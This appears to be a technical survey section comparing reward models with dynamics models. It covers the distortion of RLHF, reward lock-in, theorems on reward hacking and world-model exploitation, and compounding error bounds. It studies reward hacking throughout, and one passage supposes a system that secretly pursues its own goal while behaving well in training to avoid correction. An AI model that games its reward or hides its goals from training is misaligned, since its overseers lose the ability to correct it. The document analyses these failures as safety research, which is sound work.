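These results assume that engineers know how a judge's choices depend on the judge's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a *planner* that turns $R$ into behavior and includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$, and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

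Take an annotator who always picks the shorter of two answers. At least three explanations fit:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Short answers | Picks the preferred answer |
| Long answers | Always picks the less preferred answer |
| Has no preference | Picks the shorter one out of habit |

All three explanations predict the same choice for every future pair, so more comparisons can't separate them. If the second is true, a reward model based on the first reverses the person's preferences. Better knowledge of the environment doesn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly.

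Choosing the simplest explanation does little to rule out the second one, absurd as it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and reversing both the preference and the planner adds very little to that program. An explanation based entirely on habit can even be simpler than a realistic account of someone's desires and biases. Their argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language. They conclude that an observer needs some assumption about how people choose, which can't be learned from behavior alone. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when someone has made a mistake.

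In practice, judges' systematic mistakes are more of a concern than a reward model that is exactly backward, which few engineers need to worry about. The Bradley–Terry formula treats every departure from a judge's preferences as random, so anything a judge does consistently counts as a preference. The users who gave GPT-4o's flattering answers a thumbs-up may have valued the flattery or been misled by it. The ratings fit both explanations, and OpenAI needed its own view of good behavior to decide between them. Dynamics models don't raise this problem because the right answer is whatever the physical system actually does, even if a faulty sensor records it wrongly.

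### When judges disagree

Standard RLHF fits one score to everyone's choices, as if they all came from the same person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user" and ask whether a policy trained to please this user also serves real users well on average. In their model, each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means people's choices follow their preferences more reliably. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

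Their central example shows how comparisons can hide the best answer. With $\beta=5$, it might look like this:

| | Utility of answer A | Utility of every other answer | Chance of choosing A over another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of users | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 80% of users | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |
| All users | 0.20 on average | 0.08 on average | 50% |

The other answers also tie with each other, so every comparison splits 50-50, although A is worth 2.5 times as much to the average user as any alternative. If each user makes only one comparison, no amount of data will show that A is best. This happens because the curve that turns preferences into choices levels off. Making a preference ten times as strong raises the chance of choosing the better answer only from 62% to 99%, so the majority's mild preference can cancel out the minority's strong one.

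Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, and enough possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 for $\beta=1$, 2.5 for $\beta=5$ and 5 for $\beta=10$. As with a single judge, noisier choices carry more information about how strongly people feel.

RLHF can do much worse than this minimum, especially when a limit on KL divergence keeps the policy close to its starting point. Suppose $\beta=10$ and there are three answers. For 99.9% of users, A is worth 0.1, B is worth 0 and C is worth 1. For the other 0.1%, B is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. Comparisons with C vastly outnumber those between A and B. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B wins slightly more often because of its few supporters, so the reward model scores B above A. If the starting policy almost never gives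 answer C, and the limit keeps it that way, training pushes the policy toward B, even though A is worth about 100 times as much to the average user.

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this extra loss by training a policy that no permitted rival would beat in head-to-head comparisons, instead of fitting a score to each answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the minimum above. Part of RLHF's worst-case loss therefore comes from reducing preferences to a single score, and the rest comes from the comparisons themselves. These worst-case results don't show how much deployed systems lose.

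Developers can reduce the loss if they know which users have similar tastes. In the example with $\beta=5$, a policy that recognized the 20% could give them A and give everyone else a different answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method for learning such a policy from one comparison per user, even when the groups overlap. For a group whose members share a favorite answer, the policy's distortion approaches 1 as data accumulates, if the policy is free to give that answer. They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But if what developers know about users is unrelated to their preferences, the original minimum applies at every sample size.

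Even complete knowledge of everyone's utilities would not determine how to judge a policy. Gölz and colleagues use the average utility, but a developer might care most about the users the policy serves worst.

### When the policy changes the judge

A policy can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates them −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views.

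Suppose training counts each rating as Bob gives it. Showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −100, +100 and +100. The later ratings outweigh the first, so the best policy over three or more steps is always to show them. If training instead uses only Bob's initial ratings, the best policy is never to show them. But the same rule would keep showing them to someone who already believed in them when training began, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in".

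Engineers could improve the dynamics model by including Bob's mental state in the state and learning exactly how each item changes it. They would then know what will happen to Bob, but not whether his earlier or later ratings should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding. Each either encouraged influence that people might object to or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Engineers also can't tell from the ratings alone whether the influence is bad, since a tutor who gets a reluctant pupil to love mathematics could produce the same ratings.

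Standard RLHF limits this problem because it scores single answers with a fixed reward model, so the policy's outputs can't change the scoring during training. The problem returns if developers train on long interactions with real users or keep updating the reward model with those users' ratings.

### Environments that respond to the policy

Dynamics can also shift in response to a policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned against using patterns in past data to predict the effects of a new economic policy, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. In a standard example, a government sees that unemployment was lower in years of higher inflation, so it raises inflation to create jobs. Workers and firms then come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The *Lucas critique* resembles dynamics-model exploitation, because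 policymakers optimize against a fitted model and the pattern they relied on breaks down.

Automated trading can run into the same problem. A model fitted to past prices may correctly predict how an order moves the market. But once a policy trades by a regular rule, other traders can learn the rule and act ahead of it. The same order in what looks like the same market then leads to a different price, so the next state depends on the policy as well as on the recorded state and the action. The problem also arises in systems that deal with the public. Carroll and colleagues note that changes in users' preferences are part of the dynamics that a recommender system has to learn, at least implicitly, to maximize reward.

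A dynamics model may therefore have no one right answer for every policy. But there is still a fact about what happens under any particular policy, and running that policy can reveal it. The other traders' expectations play the same role as the open window. If engineers could measure them and add them to the state, the model would have a fixed target again. Adding Bob's mental state would also give predictions about Bob a fixed target, but it would not determine which of his ratings should count.

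### Whether reality corrects preferences

AI safety researchers have long debated a broader version of this contrast. Some argue that reality corrects false beliefs but not wrong preferences. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, and a flaw in a system's reasoning is likely to cause errors in many fields at once, so training pushes strongly against such flaws. Wrong preferences need not cause such errors, because a system that doesn't care about human welfare can predict the economy or the motion of the stars as well as one that does.

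Critics reply that a training loss corrects whatever it measures. If half the training examples reward good conduct, training penalizes bad behavior just as surely as factual errors. The feedback can also become more detailed over time, so that a system that has learned never to lie can later learn the exceptions.

The defenders answer that training responds only to behavior. Suppose a system's real goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it believes that doing what its developers want will help it reach that goal. It will behave well in training, so training won't correct the goal. They also argue that skills tend to improve together, whereas acquiring half of a goal creates no pressure to acquire the other half. Critics dispute this last point, because developers decide what training rewards and can keep rewarding the missing half.

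People often know what they want before anyone knows how to achieve it. Someone who has no idea how to engineer a plague can still object to one, and a system could learn that objection before it was able to engineer one. This is a reason to expect learned preferences to keep guiding a system as it becomes more capable and meets situations that its training never covered. However, a system that keeps learning by itself may discover options that no one thought to judge. Experiments would still correct its beliefs about those options, but it might get no feedback on whether to take them.

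Much of this dispute is about the goals of a trained policy, which are separate from what its reward model has learned. A policy could secretly pursue digits of pi even if its reward model were perfect. The critics are right that training corrects reward models, just as thermometer readings correct a dynamics model. But each correction brings the reward model closer to the judges' actual choices, including their systematic mistakes. The other side is right that nothing in this process moves it toward what the judges would have chosen if they had been better informed.

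More and broader data should lead a dynamics model to the right answer if the recorded state includes what matters and the environment doesn't adapt to the policy. The same is true of a reward model only if engineers have first decided whose preferences count, at what time, and which choices to treat as mistakes, and if the data show how strongly people feel. Otherwise, more labels give a more precise estimate of the wrong thing. Teams that work with dynamics models can also learn from RLHF that if people or markets will adapt to their policy, a model that was accurate for the old policy may be wrong for the new one.

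## Checking which proofs hold for both

However much data engineers have, they nearly always train against a model that is still somewhat wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) proved that almost every imperfect reward function ranks some policies in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) reached the same conclusion about dynamics models, but this required a different proof, and some of the surrounding results did not carry over.

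### Both failures as a reversed ranking

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$ in a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions $R$ and $R'$ *hackable* if there are two policies for which

$$J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R'}(\pi') > J_{R'}(\pi).$$

If $R$ is the true reward and $R'$ the learned one, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the return under $R'$ but lowers the return under $R$. The 2026 definition of *exploitable* has the same form, but the reward stays fixed and the two returns come from different dynamics, $T$ and $T'$.

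Suppose a policy can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or a risky one with a reward of 1 if it succeeds. The risky action succeeds 30% of the time, but the dynamics model predicts 60%.

| | Truth | Wrong dynamics | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reward for success | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of the risky action | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of the safe action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
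| Better action | Safe | Risky | Risky |

In the last column the dynamics are correct, but the reward for success is twice what it should be. Either error reverses the ranking.

Some errors don't reverse any rankings. If the dynamics model put the chance of success at 40%, it would be wrong but would still rank the safe action higher. Two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. For example, doubling a reward function gives an equivalent one. A model is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return. The theorems are about all pairs of models that are not equivalent and in which neither is trivial.

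### Why a reversal must exist

The proof is short if a policy may randomly choose one of two other policies at the start of a run and follow it throughout. If two models never reverse a pair of policies, they must share a best policy and a worst policy, since two different best policies would form a reversed pair, as would two different worst ones. We can then rescale the returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1 under both models.

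Now suppose some other policy scores 0.4 under one model and 0.6 under the other. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the best and the worst scores 0.5 under both. The first model ranks the coin-tosser above the other policy and the second ranks it below, which is a reversal. Such reversals are avoided only if every policy has the same score under both models, and then the models are equivalent. This argument holds whether the models disagree about reward or dynamics.

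Most reinforcement learning uses *stationary* policies, which choose each action from the current state alone and so can't depend on an earlier coin toss. An agent in a hallway could toss a coin once to pick left or right and keep going that way, but a stationary policy that gives each direction a 50% chance would wander back and forth.

For stationary policies, Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument that treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts $F^\pi(s,a)$. Return is linear in these counts, so the policies with the same return as a given policy lie on a flat surface through its point. A second reward function gives another flat surface through that point. If the two surfaces cross, some nearby policies lie above one and below the other, so they do better than the given policy under one reward function and worse under the other. If there are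 no such reversals, the surfaces must coincide, which makes the reward functions equivalent.

This argument fails for dynamics because visit counts depend on the dynamics. Each policy would correspond to one point under $T$ and another under $T'$, so there would be no common space in which to compare the surfaces.

Return is also not linear in the transition probabilities. For example, if a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and has probability $p$ of still running at the next step, its return is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the return is 1 if $p=0$ and 10 if $p=1$, but if $p=0.5$ it is about 1.8, not the average of 5.5. So averaging two dynamics models doesn't generally average their returns, as averaging two reward functions would. Probabilities must also be nonnegative and sum to one, so we can't freely scale or negate them in a proof as we can with rewards.

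The 2026 proof uses the policy's own action probabilities as coordinates, because these stay the same whichever model one uses. The expected returns from each state, $V^\pi$, satisfy

$$V^\pi = r^\pi+\gamma P^\pi V^\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V^\pi=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}r^\pi,$$

where $r^\pi$ lists the expected reward in each state and $P^\pi$ the chances of moving between states under the policy. Solving these equations gives a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. If the policy services the machine with probability $x$, and $p=0.5+0.4x$, the return is $1/(0.55-0.36x)$.

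At any policy, the return under each model has a gradient, the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises that return fastest. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, there is a direction in which a small step raises one return and lowers the other. A small step forward and a small step back along it give two policies that are ranked in opposite orders under the two models.

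In the remaining case, which takes most of the work in the proof, the gradients point the same way throughout some region. If two ratios of polynomials are equal throughout one small region, they are equal over the whole space. The agreement therefore extends to all policies, and the models are equivalent.

This argument holds regardless of why the returns differ. It proves the result for dynamics, recovers the older theorem for rewards, and covers systems such as WoVR, in which the dynamics and reward models are both learned and may both be wrong.

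### Which sets of policies the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open subset*, meaning that around at least one policy in the set, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The theorem still applies after bad policies are excluded, because the set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best return contains an open subset. So does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy also contains one, if the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

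A neural network may not be able to represent such a set. A task with 1,000 states and three actions has 2,000 action probabilities that can vary independently, so a controller with 1,088 parameters, like the one in the Doom experiment, can represent only a small subset of the possible policies. Language models have billions of parameters, but the number of possible prompts and answers is vastly larger. In these cases, the theorem guarantees a reversal among all policies, but not among those the network can represent. Skalse and colleagues describe one small set of policies in which a simplified reward is safe and another in which it isn't.

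### Rewriting exploitation as hacking

In the risky-action example, doubling a reward reproduced the effect of a dynamics error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this is always possible for a single reversal. Suppose $\pi$ is really better, but the dynamics model ranks $\pi'$ higher. Under the true dynamics, define a new reward

$$R'(s,a)=F^{\pi'}(s,a)-F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F$ stands for visit counts. This pays the policy for doing whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$. Under $R'$, the return of $\pi'$ exceeds that of $\pi$ by the sum of the squared differences in their visit counts, which is positive. The true reward still ranks $\pi$ higher, so the two reward functions are hackable.

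The new reward is built for one pair of policies and may misjudge others. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, give an identity that shows why. When the reward is correct and only the dynamics are wrong, the gap between a policy's true return and its predicted return is

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\hat V^\pi(s')-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}\hat V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

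Here $d^\pi$ is the share of discounted time the policy spends in each state and action in the real environment, and $\hat V^\pi(s')$ is the return the model predicts from state $s'$ onward. The expression in brackets acts like an error in the reward, but it changes with the policy because it depends on what the policy does later.

Suppose the risky action, when it succeeds, opens a room where one policy earns 1 and another earns 10. Ignoring discounting, a model that overstates the chance of success by 0.3 overvalues the action by 0.3 for the first policy and by 3 for the second. No fixed bonus for taking the action could reproduce both errors. Doubling every reward in the room would reproduce them, but it would also inflate the value of any other route into the room, including routes the model predicts correctly.

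Reward hacking can't always be rewritten as dynamics-model exploitation. In a task where the true reward is always 1 for action A and 0 for action B, with $\gamma=0.9$, always choosing A returns 10 and always choosing B returns 0. A reward model that swaps the two rewards reverses this ranking. No dynamics model can reverse it, because the reward doesn't depend on the state, so the returns stay at 10 and 0 wherever the actions lead.

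Standard RLHF is much like this example, since no later state affects an answer's score. Perfect knowledge of the dynamics would not correct an inaccurate score.

Even when the rewriting works, engineers can't use it to decide what to repair. Dharna and colleagues note that fixing a flawed reward generally means changing what the agent is rewarded for, while fixing a flawed training environment usually means changing the environment. A team whose model overstates the risky action's chance of success should collect more data on how often the action succeeds. Halving the reward for success would correct this one comparison but could make others wrong.

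### Choosing from a short list of policies

The theorem no longer applies if engineers consider only a finite list of policies, such as ten saved versions from a training run. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning each room has a true reward of 1. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, because a plan that scores higher on the proxy never has a lower true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic would rank cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, so it isn't safe.

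Small changes in the true values can determine whether a proxy is safe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, it isn't, because the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These safe cases depend on the robot having a fixed list of eight plans. If it can also choose at random among them, the proxy can rank a worse option above a better one. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. Cleaning the attic for certain scores 1 on the proxy and is truly worth 1. Cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen with 90% probability, and otherwise doing nothing, scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is truly worth 1.8.

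For finite lists of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function has a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the reward function into its own negative, which reverses every ranking. Just before the first pair of policies changes places, the two must tie, and the reward function at that tie is a safe proxy. The 2026 paper adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or produce a tie, and none of these is a safe proxy of the required kind.

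The proof doesn't give engineers a practical way to find a safe proxy, because it starts from the true reward. It also has no direct counterpart for dynamics, since the negative of a transition probability isn't a probability. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that no other proof could establish a general guarantee for dynamics under the same conditions.

The counterexample has two rooms with two buttons in each. The left button gives a reward of 1 in room A, the right button gives a reward of 1 in room B, and the other two buttons give nothing. A run is equally likely to start in either room. One policy always presses the rewarded button, one never does, and one always presses left. With $\gamma=0.9$, their returns are 10, 0 and something between 0.5 and 9.5, depending on how the rooms connect. Every possible dynamics model ranks the three policies in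 the same order, so all the models are equivalent and no theorem can guarantee that a safe, non-equivalent one exists.

The counterexample shows that the existence theorem fails, but no dynamics model in it can be exploited, so it doesn't show that dynamics models are more dangerous than reward models on a short list. The paper's abstract still presents this result as bad news, because the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward don't rule out exploitation. Nobody has yet found a simple test for which lists are safe for dynamics models.

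Experiments show that inaccurate dynamics models can rank a short list of policies well. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a learned simulator on eight robot policies whose success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. The learned simulator's estimates were off by up to 7 percentage points, but it ranked all eight correctly. A second learned simulator underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points and misordered several. The policies differed clearly in skill, which made them easier to rank than policies of similar skill.

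Ariq and Ahmad ranked 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, one with a running cheetah and the other with a walking two-legged figure. Their rank correlations correspond to ordering about 2% of pairs wrongly for the cheetah and 10% for the walker. A model can rank policies well despite large errors if the errors are similar across policies, because they then cancel in each comparison.

### What the theorems leave open

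A reversal may be too small to matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the true dynamics with two wrong models in a three-state example with $\gamma=0.9$, where returns range from 0 to 10. A reversal of 2 means that the true dynamics and the wrong model favor different choices, each by at least 2 points. One model's transition probabilities were off by up to 0.81, and its largest reversal was 0.66. The other's were off by up to 0.64, but its largest reversal was 4.35. The size of the error alone was therefore a poor guide to how large the reversal could be, although the paper also proves an upper limit that depends on that error and the effective horizon.

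An optimizer may also never reach the policies that the proxy misranks, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking." Their definition counts reversals in both directions, so it includes excellent policies that score badly on the proxy. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so a reward that undervalues doing so does little harm.

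Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true return in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They mixed a true reward with a random one to create proxies of varying quality, then optimized each proxy more and more strongly. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Reversals exist for almost any imperfect proxy, but in most of these cases optimization didn't produce such a fall. Because the rewards were random, the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens with reward models trained on human judgments.

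Other definitions depend on what happens during training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) counts a policy update as reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that the older definition is too restrictive, because a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to a rescaled copy of the true reward. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on a starting policy's behavior, as average speed does with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. Under their definition, hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true return below the starting policy's.

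Whether a training run counts as hacking can depend on the definition. Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers starts at 50, rises to 70 and then falls to 60 while the reward model's score keeps rising. The fall from 70 to 60 is hacking under the update-based definition and overoptimization in the usual sense. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking, because the final policy is still better than the initial one.

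The update-based definition also works for dynamics. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten of their ranked policies on each task for 500 more steps against the fixed dynamics model, and report reversal rates of 30% for the cheetah and 20% for the walker. One cheetah policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, though, predicted returns also fell, but by less than real returns. The model mostly underestimated the damage, and the policies weren't systematically finding ways to raise their predicted return.

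Both inevitability theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions. This suits language models better than robots, since a model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit has a finite, though enormous, number of possible answers. A robot arm has continuous joint angles, and its cameras show only part of the scene. The 2026 paper leaves continuous and partly observed tasks to future work. It notes that solving the continuous case might also solve the partly observed one, because one can rewrite a partly observed task as a continuous task whose state is the agent's beliefs.

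The inevitability result holds for both reward models and dynamics models if the task is finite and the policy set contains an open subset. Under those conditions, a team in either field should assume that its imperfect model misranks some policies unless it can show that the model is equivalent to the truth. The guarantee that a short list of policies has a safe proxy reward does not carry over to dynamics. A safeguard proved against reward errors also covers a dynamics error only if the rewritten reward meets the proof's assumptions for every pair of policies the team cares about. A proof that a policy can't exploit its dynamics model doesn't protect against a wrong reward.

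## Working out how errors grow with the length of the task

The theorems on reversed rankings show that reversals exist, but not how large they can be. Their size depends partly on the number of steps in the task. A reward error changes the score of the step where it occurs, while a dynamics error also puts the policy in the wrong state for later steps. The same small dynamics error can therefore have a larger effect in a longer task.

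### Following an error through a run

Suppose the thermostat can set its heater to any power, and its reward model scores every step 0.1 too high. If the dynamics model is right, the imagined temperatures match the real ones, and only the scores are wrong. With discount factor $\gamma$, the total error is $0.1(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 point for $\gamma=0.9$.

Now suppose the reward is right but the dynamics model predicts each new temperature 0.1°F too high. After one step, the imagined room is 0.1°F warmer than the real one. The model starts its next prediction from that wrong temperature and adds another 0.1°F. The thermostat also sets its power based on the temperature it reads, so it sets a different power in the imagined room. After two steps, the gap combines what remains of the first error, the effect of the different power, and the new error.

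How much of an old gap remains depends on the environment and the policy. A *Lipschitz constant* limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes by one unit. Let $L_f$ be this limit for the dynamics, $L_r$ for the reward and $L_\pi$ for the policy. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, show that if the real and imagined states are $d_t$ apart at step $t$, then

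$$d_{t+1}\le L_f(1+L_\pi)\,d_t+\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ is the model's largest one-step error. The 1 in the parentheses accounts for the difference in state, and $L_\pi$ for the difference in action. Writing $c=L_f(1+L_\pi)$ and starting with no gap, we get

$$d_t\le \varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\,(1+c+c^2+\dots+c^{t-1}).$$

If $c=0.96$, old errors slowly fade, and the gap never exceeds 25 times the one-step error. If $c=1.2$, old errors grow, and the upper bound on the gap is 26 times the one-step error after 10 steps and about 45,000 times after 50.

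A gap of $d_t$ changes the reward at that step by at most $L_r(1+L_\pi)d_t$. Discounting these differences, adding them up and including the reward model's own largest error $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ gives the bound

$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}+m\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma},\qquad m=\frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{1-\gamma c}.$$

Dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies both errors by the effective horizon. The dynamics error is also multiplied by $m$, because each error carries over into later states. This multiplier grows as $\gamma c$ approaches 1, and the bound holds only if $\gamma c$ is below 1.

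Take $\gamma=0.9$, $L_f=0.8$, $L_\pi=0.2$ and $L_r=1$. The multiplier for reward error is $1/0.1=10$. For dynamics error, $\gamma c=0.9\times0.8\times1.2=0.864$, and the multiplier is $1.08/(0.1\times0.136)$, or about 79. Small changes in $L_f$ have a large effect:

| $L_f$ | $\gamma c$ | Multiplier for reward error | Multiplier for dynamics error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 0.864 | 10 | 79 |
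| 0.9 | 0.972 | 10 | 386 |
| 1.0 | 1.08 | 10 | No bound |

The dynamics error is in units of the state, such as degrees, and the reward error is in points, so these numbers don't mean that dynamics errors are eight times as harmful when $L_f=0.8$.

### How loose the bound is

The bound assumes the worst at every step, including that the policy's reaction widens the gap. A sensible thermostat's reaction narrows it, because the thermostat heats less when the room is warmer. Suppose the temperature's deviation from its target follows $s'=0.8s+0.8a$, and the policy is $a=-0.2s$. The Lipschitz constants are the same as before, but each step now shrinks an existing gap to 64% of its size. The gap levels off at 2.8 times the one-step error, whereas the bound allows 25 times.

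Timor and colleagues tested the bound on 525 cases, each with a known environment and a slightly altered copy of it. The bound held in every case, but the median ratio of the bound to the actual error was about 65. This ratio was 29 on standard control problems with linear dynamics and 286 on synthetic ones. In the closest cases, the actual error came within 0.1% of the bound. The bound is therefore a valid limit but a poor estimate of the error to expect. All the test environments were deterministic.

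The bound is also hard to apply, because $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ are the largest errors anywhere. In practice, teams measure average error on held-out data, as Timor and colleagues did in a separate experiment on how error falls with more data. A bound calculated from the average may fail for exactly the policies that exploit the model.

### Dividing a data budget

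A team that trains both models has to decide how much to spend on recorded transitions and how much on reward labels. Timor and colleagues assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples, with exponents $\alpha$ for dynamics and $\beta$ for reward. The split that minimizes their bound is then

$$\frac{\text{spending on transitions}}{\text{spending on reward labels}}=m\cdot\frac{\alpha\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{\beta\,\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}},$$

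where $m$ is the multiplier from the bound and the errors are those that remain at the best split. Dividing each amount by the price of one sample gives the number of samples to buy. The multiplier $m$ is 7.9 in the worked example but only 1.2 if $\gamma$ falls to 0.5. In shorter tasks, dynamics errors have less time to spread, so more of the money should go to reward labels.

In a small synthetic environment, the fitted curves imply that ten times as much data cuts the dynamics error by 22% and the reward error by 89%. One likely reason is that a reward is a single number, while the next state has many. The reward model also had the same architecture as the network that defined the true reward, so a perfect fit was possible. That may not be true when rewards are learned from human choices, so the reward error may not fall as fast.

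The formula is more useful for deciding which way to shift a budget than for setting one. On 30 control problems, the ratios it gave were typically about 2,000 times too high. When the researchers replaced the Lipschitz constants with measurements of how strongly each error affected the return, the typical discrepancy on simple nonlinear tests fell to about 6%. These measurements require evaluating the policy in altered versions of the environment, which the researchers concede may be impractical at scale.

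How useful cheap reward labels are depends on whether their errors are random or systematic. Suppose each of 100 rewards has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the errors partly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of 1. If every reward is instead 0.1 too high, the total error is 10. Timor and colleagues prove a related result for REINFORCE, a basic method that improves a policy by averaging over many runs. Random reward errors make its updates noisier, which more runs can reduce, but systematic errors can push the updates in a wrong direction however many runs it averages. A fixed reward model's errors are systematic because it gives the same answer the same wrong score every time.

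### How long a horizon is safe

The Lipschitz bound needs a distance between states. Many tasks have no natural distance, and in others a small distance can matter a lot. The older *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, compares probabilities instead. The dynamics error $\delta$ is now the largest *total variation distance* between the true and predicted distributions over next states, meaning the share of probability the model puts in the wrong place. If an action succeeds 30% of the time and the model predicts 60%, this distance is 0.3.

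Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective horizon. At each step, the model has a chance of up to $\delta$ of sending the policy to a wrong state. From there, the rest of the return, worth up to $h$, may be wrong. There are about $h$ steps at which this can happen, so the total error can reach roughly $\delta h^2$. The exact limit, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024, is slightly lower:

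$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this limit to calculate how far ahead a policy can safely plan. Suppose the true dynamics favor one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ points, and the model favors the other by more than $\varepsilon$. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Neither error can exceed $B$, so such a reversal is impossible if $B\le\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the *safe horizon*

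$$H=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}+\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}.$$

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=1$, this simplifies to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$.

The same argument works for a reward model that is wrong by at most $e$ per step. Its error on any policy is at most $he$, so reversals larger than $\varepsilon$ are impossible if $h\le\varepsilon/e$. For a tolerance of 1 point, the limits are:

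| One-step error | Safe horizon for dynamics error | Safe horizon for reward error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 100 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 10,000 steps |

Making a model 100 times as accurate extends its safe horizon about tenfold if it is a dynamics model and a hundredfold if it is a reward model. Comparing across a row is misleading, though, because a dynamics error of 0.01 means that 1% of the probability is misplaced, while a reward error of 0.01 means that the reward is off by a hundredth of a point. We can't tell from the calculation which of these accuracies is easier to achieve.

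The dynamics limit can't be improved without further assumptions, because some environments reach it. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 point per step until it breaks. One maintenance routine never breaks it, and another breaks it with a probability of 1% at each step, but the model swaps the two risks. At an effective horizon of 11 steps, the safe routine is worth 11 points and the risky one 10, so choosing by the model loses 1 point. At a horizon of 101 steps, the routines are worth 101 and 50.5 points, so the loss is 50.5. A reward error of 0.01 per step would add up to only 1.01 points over that longer horizon.

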